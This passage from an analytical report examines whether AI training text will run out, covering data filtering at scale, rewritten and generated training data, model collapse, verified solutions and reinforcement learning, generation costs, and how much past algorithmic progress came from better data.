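The point at which the flip occurs depends on the assumptions. It comes at about 100T tokens with a yield of 0.2, and at about 22T with R* = 8, the value Lovelace and colleagues estimated for standard weight decay. Overfitting would make it come even earlier. A compute-optimal run on 40T tokens has 2 trillion parameters. For that run, the simplest version of their law, with strong weight decay, adds 0.55 to the loss after 40 passes over the good pool but only 0.004 after four passes over the larger one. The 0.55 figure is far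 outside the range of their experiments, but overfitting clearly penalizes the smaller pool more.

### Whether large models need less filtering

The example makes filtering less useful at scale because good text runs out. The BETR experiments suggest that large models also benefit from looser filters when it does not. With no repetition, the best share of the pool to keep was 3 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP, 10 per cent at 10²² and 30 per cent at 10²³, the last partly by extrapolation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* summarises the trend as

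F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the compute of today's largest runs. But the shift was much slower when a model of fixed size trained on more text, so overtrained models may need strict filters for longer.

Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Li and colleagues' raw pool, repeating each sample for as many passes as helped. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The smallest models did worse with raw text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the raw text than on any filtered version.

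They then added text meant to be useless. Random strings of letters did large models little harm. Adding web pages with their words in random order helped, probably because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to learn good and bad text separately, while a small model has to give up some of one to learn the other. Fluent but false text could still do harm, although in a small check of web pages related to exam questions, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

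Raw text needed more passes to outperform filtered text as the sample grew. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to outperform one trained on the version filtered with basic rules, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. If this trend holds for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about a thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and the largest training runs would reach it in early 2031 if their compute grows fivefold a year.

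The two extrapolations differ so much partly because they start from different pools. The BETR formula applies to keeping all text that passes basic rules, while Mohri and colleagues' estimate applies to keeping the text those rules reject. Together they suggest that developers will loosen their classifiers long before they stop removing spam. Neither extrapolation is precise, and Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full pool.

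Dataset rankings in Li and colleagues' benchmark are stable across model sizes, which suggests that filtering matters just as much for larger models when they also have larger pools of text to select from. With those larger pools, even a strict filter leaves nearly enough text to train on without repeating any, so the benchmark does not test what happens when good text runs short.

The largest controlled comparison among these studies trained each 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4T tokens, using 6 × 10²² FLOP. The model trained on the whole lightly filtered pool averaged 63.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 64.8 when DCLM-Baseline's classifier selected the data and 66.5 when BETR did. Most of the classifier's advantage over the full pool came from MMLU, where the model trained on its selection scored 63.1, compared with 54.6 for the full-pool model. These two models scored about the same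 on several other benchmarks.

The advantage shrank with longer training. Models trained on text selected by a version of BETR aimed at other benchmarks scored 4.9 points higher than models trained on the unfiltered pool after 140 billion tokens, and 1.7 points higher after 1.4 trillion, even though neither run was long enough to repeat the selected text. Points may be harder to gain at higher scores, so the compute saving may not have shrunk as much.

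Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6T tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. It scored 64 per cent on MMLU, close to the 66 per cent of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. This shows that strict filtering can still help at that scale, although Llama 3 8B differed in more than its data. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is about 9,000 times larger, and leading developers publish little about how they filter their data.

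### What discarded text could add to the stock

The forecast of when text will run out assigns no value to the 410T tokens of indexed web text that its filter rejects. The BETR results imply a yield of 0.12 for the unselected part of their pool. If the rejected web text had the same yield, it would add 50T tokens of good text to the 100T already counted. The effective stock would grow by half, from 400T to about 600T, and text would run out about six months later.

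Training on that text would take about eight times as much compute per unit of effective data as training on fresh good text. The true yield could be lower, because much of the discarded web would fail even basic filtering rules, or higher, if larger models learn more from poor text. Developers can also have a model rewrite poor pages before training on them, as Nvidia did for part of its Nemotron-CC dataset.

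## Experiments on machine-generated text and self-generated tasks

Having a model rewrite existing pages is the most cautious way to get training text from it, because the facts still come from a page that a person wrote. A developer can also have a model write new text, such as textbook chapters, from what it has already learned, or attempt problems whose solutions a program can check. People call all three synthetic data, but their information comes from different sources. A faithful rewrite adds no information to the original page, and a generated textbook adds none to what the model had already learned. Checked solutions can add information, because the program rules out wrong answers that the model could not have recognised by itself.

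### Rewriting compared with natural text

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) set the pattern for later experiments. It used a model to rewrite web pages in other styles, such as questions and answers, and trained new models on the rewritten and original text together. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture predicted varied text better than models trained on twice as much real data. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* reports smaller gains from rewriting better sources, so rewriting partly serves the same purpose as filtering out poor text.

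Nvidia rewrote web text to increase the supply of training data. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, wanted enough text for a run of 15T tokens, which is more than strict filters leave. They combined several classifiers, relaxed the fixed rules and had a model rewrite part of the text. At first Nvidia rewrote only its best web pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it applied five rewriting prompts to pages of medium-high quality from 110 Common Crawl snapshots and got 2.1T new tokens, more than the whole of FineWeb-Edu. Determining how useful those tokens are for training requires controlled comparisons.

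Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With larger amounts of training text, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. The benefit comes from the combination, because models trained only on rewritten text did no better than models trained only on natural text. A rewritten token used alone is therefore worth about one natural token, but it would have to be worth 13 to explain a fivefold gain if the value of a mixture were the weighted average of its tokens' values.

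The comparison also favors rewriting, because the natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A developer that already filters its data would probably gain less. Kang and colleagues extrapolated to larger models and found that a high share of rewritten text works less well for them than for small models.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used stronger baselines. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. In the mixtures below, half of the tokens come from high-scoring FineWeb pages and half from rewritten text.

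| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages with low educational scores | 8.8 |
| FineWeb pages with high educational scores | 11.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 13.8 |
| Mixture with low-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials | 13.0 |
| Mixture with high-scoring pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Mixture with high-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Mixture with high-scoring pages rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
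| Mixture with high-scoring pages rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.3 |

Turning pages into problems, tables or lessons beat good filtering, but plain paraphrase did not. The result most relevant to a data shortage involves rewritten low-scoring pages. Replacing half of the high-scoring text with them raised the average from 11.8 to 13.0, so rewriting can make useful training text out of pages that a strict filter would discard.

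Part of the gain may come from practice with the tests' format. In a later comparison, text rewritten as tables raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points over DCLM-Baseline but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, from 9.3 to 7.7. Adding natural text helped with everyday language, and mixtures of natural and rewritten text beat rewritten text alone in all four new formats.

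Kang and colleagues found that a mixture with about 30 per cent rewritten text worked best, while Niklaus and colleagues found a peak between 60 and 80 per cent. Much of this gap is probably due to the different measures they used, because training on natural prose improves loss on natural prose, while training on questions and explanations improves scores on exam-style benchmarks. Both teams found that very large generators were unnecessary. Llama models with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than those with 3 billion, but models with 70 billion brought no further gain. For most of the prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tried, 1 billion parameters were enough.

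### Rewriting compared with repetition

Repeated text is the fairer comparison for machine-generated text, because a developer that has run out of good text would otherwise repeat it. According to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, the training data for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, included rewritten text on knowledge and mathematics because it worked better than repeating the originals.

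In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave each model a tenth of its compute-optimal text. A generator with about 1 billion parameters paraphrased this text and turned it into questions, comparisons and reasoning. They trained the generator with rewards for clear writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model being trained. Whenever that model stopped improving, they retrained the generator and produced another set of rewrites. The table gives the number of fresh tokens that would have produced the same benchmark accuracy.

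| Model size | Distinct tokens | Value with repetition | Value with rewriting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

Training with the rewards raised the share of question-and-answer rewrites that were faithful to their source from 35 to 96 per cent. Prompting the untrained generator to do the same two tasks closed 39 per cent of the gap between repeated and fresh text, while the full method closed 79 per cent.

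These ratios probably overstate the gain in effective data. Yu and Xiong measured the gain on nine tests, and they steered the generator towards text that resembled a collection of instruction tasks. On held-out web text, the 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss was 2.86 with repetition and 2.77 with rewriting. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that difference corresponds to about twice as much text, rather than 3.7 times as much.

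In a separate experiment that measured performance by loss throughout, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reused their earlier setting of 200 million distinct tokens and unlimited compute, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewriting every page up to 32 times. A carefully regularised 300-million-parameter model trained on the originals and rewrites did as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real text, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to help. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations between the parts of the original page, in place of rewrites, raised it to 1.80.

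If demand for text grows 2.4 times a year, a gain of 1.8 times across the whole web would postpone the exhaustion of text by about eight months. Yu and Xiong's ratios would postpone it by about a year and a half to two years. Both delays are modest, but they add to the delay from repeating data, and Kim and colleagues found that rewriting also improved on ensembling.

These experiments do not show whether a frontier developer would gain as much, because the generators had learned from far more text than the models trained on their output, and a frontier developer has no stronger model to use as a generator. When Yu and Xiong built the generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, the ratio fell only from 5.2 to 4.8, which suggests that most of the benefit does not depend on a stronger generator. However, outside models still supplied the rewards, so some outside knowledge could have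 entered through them.

### New text from a model's own knowledge

Results are worse when a model writes without a source page. Kang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters on topics drawn from Common Crawl. Models trained only on these textbooks had notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did not, and the one-third mixture's advantage seemed to shrink as models got larger. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks and stories, scored 10.3, well below DCLM-Baseline's 13.8.

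Generated textbooks can pass knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one, which helps a developer that is catching up. They offer less to the developer of the strongest model, because the generator's knowledge came from text that the developer already has. This limit is clearest when a model generates text without any prompt. Kim and colleagues had improved a single model by training it on unprompted text from another model of the same kind, but in 2026 they found that ensembles of models trained this way levelled off at a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.31 for ensembles trained only on real text. The generated text had helped each model learn more from the data, but ensembling already provided the same benefit.

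### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model is trained on the previous model's output, and called the resulting decline model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one web page in a million contains a certain dialect word. A random sample of a million pages has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample without the word will hardly ever write it, so the next model has almost no chance of learning it. Each generation loses more rare words and unusual ideas, with no source from which to recover them. Errors also accumulate, because each model copies the previous model's errors and adds its own.

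This account assumes that generated text replaces the original. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can keep the human text and add generated text to it, which largely avoids collapse. A simple statistical example shows why. Suppose a model estimates some quantity from a batch of noisy data, with an expected squared error of v, and then generates the next batch from its estimate. If each new batch replaces the old one, every generation adds another v:

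Error after k generations = v × k

If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the data. Its noise moves the estimate by 1/k as much, which adds v/k² to the squared error:

Error after k generations = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

After ten generations, the error is 10v with replacement and 1.55v with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.64v, however many generations follow. Accumulation avoids collapse, but it does not provide the benefit of more useful data. Ten batches of real data would have cut the error to a tenth of v.

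Later tests give conflicting results on how much generated text is safe. Kang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1 per cent generated text harmed a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In their own, much larger experiments, Kang and colleagues found no such harm from rewritten web pages over a single generation. With generated textbooks, they saw some of the damage that collapse theory predicts, especially when the models had little training text. They did not train a chain of models on one another's output.

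Machine-generated text can lose variety even in a single generation. Niklaus and colleagues had several small models write 10,000 mathematics problems each. Over three-quarters of the outputs from a Qwen model began the same way, while those from a SmolLM2 model had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, the Qwen model always supplied a problem and a solution, while the SmolLM2 model gave a complete solution only 68 per cent of the time. Models trained on the SmolLM2 text nevertheless performed better.

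### Solutions that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a developer can generate many attempts at a problem and use a program to keep the ones that work, by running code against tests or comparing answers with a known result. Epoch AI argues that this lets developers turn compute into good training data, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model that solves a problem in only 1 per cent of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 500. The developer can then train the model on the successful attempt, or use reinforcement learning to make the steps that led to it more likely. No person has to write the solution, and the model can learn to reliably solve problems it previously solved only occasionally.

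The method depends on how accurately the checker rejects wrong answers. If a model is right 1 per cent of the time and the checker wrongly accepts 2 per cent of incorrect answers, about two-thirds of the accepted answers will be wrong, and generating more attempts will not change that share. For this reason, Epoch AI expects quality to level off where checks are imperfect. It also notes that on most tasks, extra compute for each answer stops helping after a 10- to 100-fold increase.

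Developers do not always check answers, however. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that many of the developers' data pipelines skip verification of the final answer and rely on varied tasks based on real material. For example, the developers built office tasks from 1.3 million PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in a set of code repositories. Stronger models wrote many of the solutions. Because this approach depends on human documents for its tasks and better models for its answers, it does less than checked solutions to reduce a leading developer's dependence on either.

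### How much reinforcement learning can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that training on checked tasks gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. He estimated that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of compute than pretraining. Every token provides information in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns only whether it succeeded.

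Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 corresponds to 2.8 bits of information per token, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Pretraining a model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 2N FLOP per token to generate and 6N to train on, or 80,000N in total, and its pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit. Reinforcement learning therefore provides about 38,000 times less information per FLOP than pretraining. If the model passes only 1 per cent of the time, the average result provides 0.08 bits, and the ratio rises to almost half a million.

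At the more favourable rate, a model with 1 trillion active parameters could make about 12 billion attempts with 10²⁷ FLOP. The results would contain as many bits as about 4 billion tokens of text, less than a thousandth of the 18 trillion tokens in a compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor substitute for text as a source of facts.

Some bits are much more useful than others, so the comparison does not show that this training is a poor use of compute. Most of the information in a web page concerns details such as names and choices of wording, which have little effect on whether a model can solve a problem. A test result gives direct information about that ability. Developers can also get more information from each attempt by choosing tasks that the model passes about half the time, or by grading separate steps. Longer tasks reduce the information gained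 per token, because each result takes more tokens to obtain.

Practical results support this reply. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning for improvements across Claude Sonnet models that had almost the same pretraining loss. In an analysis included in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg concluded that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

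### Whether the gains spread

There is only weak evidence that training on mathematics and code improves every ability. If it did, a shortage of text in other fields would matter much less. A broad index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index covers many subjects, but most benchmarks have answers that are easy to mark, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as writing a persuasive essay or giving sound advice, where good training signals are hardest to produce.

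Gains can be uneven even between fields where answers are easy to check. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering, although Astra was ahead overall. Differences in training other than reinforcement learning could also explain this pattern. Epoch AI suggests that models could judge stories or research papers as programs check code. A judge model can be mistaken or favour a particular style, so imperfect checks would be a more serious problem for stories and papers than for code.

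Reinforcement learning still benefits from more text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers continued pretraining it, mostly on code, before reinforcement learning. In tests with a smaller model, longer runs of this extra pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning. A shortage of text in a field could therefore limit how much models gain from training on checked tasks in that field.

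### What generation costs

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that generating a complete training set would roughly double the compute needed to train a model. The estimate assumes a generator with N parameters and a new model trained with ten times as much compute. If both are compute-optimal, the new model has about 3.2 (√10) times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N FLOP per token.

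The generator normally takes 2N FLOP to write a token, but its ordinary output would be too poor to train a better model. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the generator reasons step by step. Its earlier research found that this could improve answers as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, while making them ten times as expensive to produce. Generation then takes 20N FLOP per token:

Generation ÷ training = 20N ÷ 19N ≈ 1.05

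The total is about 2.1 times the compute for training on natural text. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total compute, relative to natural text |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's case | 2.1 times |
| New model has 100 times the generator's training compute | 4.3 times |
| Developer discards nine of every ten outputs | 11.5 times |
| Generated text has a yield of 0.5 | 4.1 times |
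| Generated text makes up 30 per cent of the data | 1.3 times |
| Developer uses each generated token for four passes, ignoring the slight loss from repetition | 1.3 times |
| A 1-billion-parameter model rewrites text for a model with 1 trillion | Under 1.001 times |

The weakest assumption is that reasoning improves all kinds of text as much as it improves answers to problems. A model can work out a proof by thinking for longer, but not the date of a battle it never read about. Epoch AI calls its estimate very speculative and said in 2024 that no one had yet shown the technique working at scale in frontier pretraining. The discard rate matters more for checked solutions, because most attempts at a hard problem may fail. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as to train it.

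Rewriting takes far less compute because a small generator is enough. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 Nvidia H100 chip-hours. At that rate, rewriting 56T tokens, the compute-optimal amount for GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute, would take 1.7 million chip-hours. Training with that much compute would take about 650 million chip-hours, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, so rewriting would add less than 1 per cent. An earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter generator was about 30 times slower, and rewriting at that speed would add about 8 per cent.

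Small experiments give a less favourable impression, because the generator is large compared with the model being trained. Training and running the generator took 27 per cent of the total computing time for Yu and Xiong's 400-million-parameter model and 19 per cent for their 1.1-billion-parameter model. The share should keep falling as models grow, provided the generator can stay small.

Public estimates of training compute usually leave out the generation of synthetic data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count it as a research cost that comes before the final run. A developer could therefore rely heavily on generated text without visibly increasing the compute of its largest training run.

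There is no comparable figure for how much compute synthetic data saves at the frontier. Epoch AI lists none in its work on software progress or in the autumn 2026 entries of its *Data Insights*. The September 2026 essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* did not test whether synthetic data can effectively expand a body of training text.

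## Measuring how much past progress came from better data

Forecasts of AI usually assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold every year. Forecasters often call this algorithmic progress, but better training data also contributes to it. The distinction matters if text is scarce, because much of the improvement in public training data came from selecting better pages from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better that selection can get.

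### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers express such gains as a compute multiplier, the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the compute needed for a given performance. If this year's methods match last year's best model with a third of the compute, the multiplier for the year is 3.

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways of estimating it. The first is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with record-low compute, and measure how fast the record falls. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which implies a 240 million-fold (5¹²) improvement a year. The second is to fit a statistical model of ability, compute and release date to many models at once. Ho and coauthors did this in 2024 and estimated a threefold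 improvement a year, but they assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold.

Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, gives 6× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16× to 60× a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year and lists data as a separate driver of progress.

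Ho's own best guess is that efficiency rises 10-fold a year, including gains from training after pretraining, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the broadly similar designs of OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold between them. Ho suggests that most of the gain may have come from better data, or that a few changes in method may have become more valuable as developers used more compute.

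### The argument that data did most of the work

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that much of AI's past progress came from better data. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes this almost entirely to a dataset that is larger and much more closely aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Spending on data also supports this view. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI developers.

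Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. Llama 2 probably stores more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen 3 does, but no benchmark measures this.

Millidge wrote from experience and offered no measurements. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of more compute, since Qwen 3's dataset was 18 times the size of Llama 2's.

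Some of the apparent gain from better data comes from compute that wasn't counted. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, but the 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models for this reason and still found a sixfold yearly gain, so distillation cannot explain all of the gain.

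As a direct test, Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new datasets to see which change mattered more.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and Jerry Han, a college student, ran such a test and published it in September 2026. Patel had announced the test a month earlier in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

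For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public dataset and one public model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser and training settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose text was selected using a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. The researchers trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, picked the best model size for each compute budget, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

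| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 |

Because multipliers compound, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives data about two-thirds. The two changes together cut compute 15-fold, but they would have cut it 44-fold if their gains had been independent. The gains therefore overlapped, and the separate figures overstate what each change adds once the other is in place.

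Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because a fixed effect for the recipe plus a fixed effect for the dataset explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Both results can be true, since equal increases in score need not correspond to equal multiples of compute. The 88 per cent figure also comes from a single budget, with one training run for each combination of recipe and dataset.

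The experiment measured the effect of better text selection, not of a larger supply. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, so even the smallest dataset was big enough to train on without repeating text. A compute-optimal run with GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute would have to repeat OpenWebText about 6,000 times. At that scale, the size of the newer datasets would matter a lot, while strict selection would probably matter less, as Patel and Han themselves expect.

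They also warn that small runs understate the value of work on models. Much of that work keeps very large training runs from failing, which doesn't show up as a compute multiplier in a small run that would have succeeded anyway. Other improvements may be too small to detect in small runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on Canon layers, a small addition to the architecture that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. An earlier comparison, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, had found no benefit from them. With at least ten times as many tokens and a better dataset, Transformers with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison. The earlier comparison had already used about 80 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs.

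The choice of benchmarks also mattered. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and court opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and that different data would do better on programming tests.

A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar split. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 but only $73 with nanochat, a recent open project, or about 600 times less. The post's guesses, chosen to fit that total, are a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. Because these are guesses and the comparison again uses a small model and general-knowledge tests, the calculation adds only a little support.

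### Improvements that matter more at scale

Ho and coauthors estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain among changes to models. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

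They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. In both cases the reducible loss fell as a power of compute, but with different exponents, 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C, divided by C, therefore grows as

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only trained bigger models would have seemed to make algorithmic progress every year.

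Extrapolated to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the results give this breakdown.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else tested, plus mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The Chinchilla row shows that an algorithmic gain can depend on the supply of text, because developers needed extra tokens to get it.

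The yearly rate also depends on the baseline model. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but keeps a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the single switch to the Transformer.

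These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times the compute used to train it. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent gives totals from 485 to about 36,000. The list of changes is also incomplete. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* names many techniques in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the paper did not test, including a more compact form of attention and training the model to predict several tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2-fold advantage, but Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grew with compute and reached 7-fold and 20-fold.

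Scale-dependence also fails to explain some recent progress. Ho points out that models improved over the year before the review even though training compute grew little, and better data explains this improvement more easily. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used under 10²⁶ FLOP poses the same problem for scale-dependence, although reinforcement learning could also account for those gains.

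### Why loss and benchmarks give different answers

Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested all their models on the web dataset C4, so they could not have found any gain from better data. Testing models trained on different datasets on the same text would not solve the problem, because loss on a fixed text partly depends on how closely the training data resembles it. Training on a dataset such as FineWeb-Edu can raise a model's exam scores while making it worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

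Benchmarks can detect better data, but their scores also rise when the training data resembles the benchmark, as the filtering experiments showed. Estimates based on loss will therefore tend to miss the contribution of data, while estimates based on benchmarks may exaggerate it.

| Estimate | Measure | Yearly multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and coauthors, 2024 | Loss | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
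| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Patel and Han | Ten benchmarks | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Many benchmarks | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not comparable because Gundlach and colleagues' range reflects only the 25 per cent change in exponents, while Patel and Han's is one standard deviation. Their low rate also excludes reinforcement learning, new tokenizers, synthetic data and anything that helps only at larger scale.

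The gap between the total in Gundlach and colleagues' paper and the earlier 22,000 was a factor of about 3 in the first version and is 6.5 in the current one. Some forum readers took the paper as evidence that data drove most progress, while others took the gap as an upper limit on what data had contributed in eleven years. Alex Fogelson, a coauthor, disagreed that data must fill the gap and said the paper doesn't claim that data explains improvements in capabilities more broadly. The paper measures efficiency using loss, and the relationship between loss and performance on real tasks is not well understood.

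The paper lists several things that could fill the gap, including data selection, tokenizers, minor innovations and error in the exponents, which could account for all of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the published literature that better datasets gave a gain of no more than a factor of about 3, but considered this too uncertain to include in their total. Their estimate is lower than Patel and Han's 12.0 partly because it comes from comparisons at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP among web datasets, most of which were within a factor of 3 of one another.

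### Whether gains from data can continue

If data supplied two-thirds of a tenfold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, and then stopped contributing, the yearly gain would fall to about 2.2-fold. This is only an illustration, because the two-thirds split comes from small pretraining runs and Ho's tenfold figure covers all of training. Still, it shows how much a forecast could depend on the source of past progress.

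*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of good data among the things that could hold back AI progress. It also gives a counterargument from the 2024 work by Ho and coauthors, that most past improvements had the same effect as adding data, which would make a shortage less serious. Ho now calls that evidence weak because the estimates were very uncertain and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

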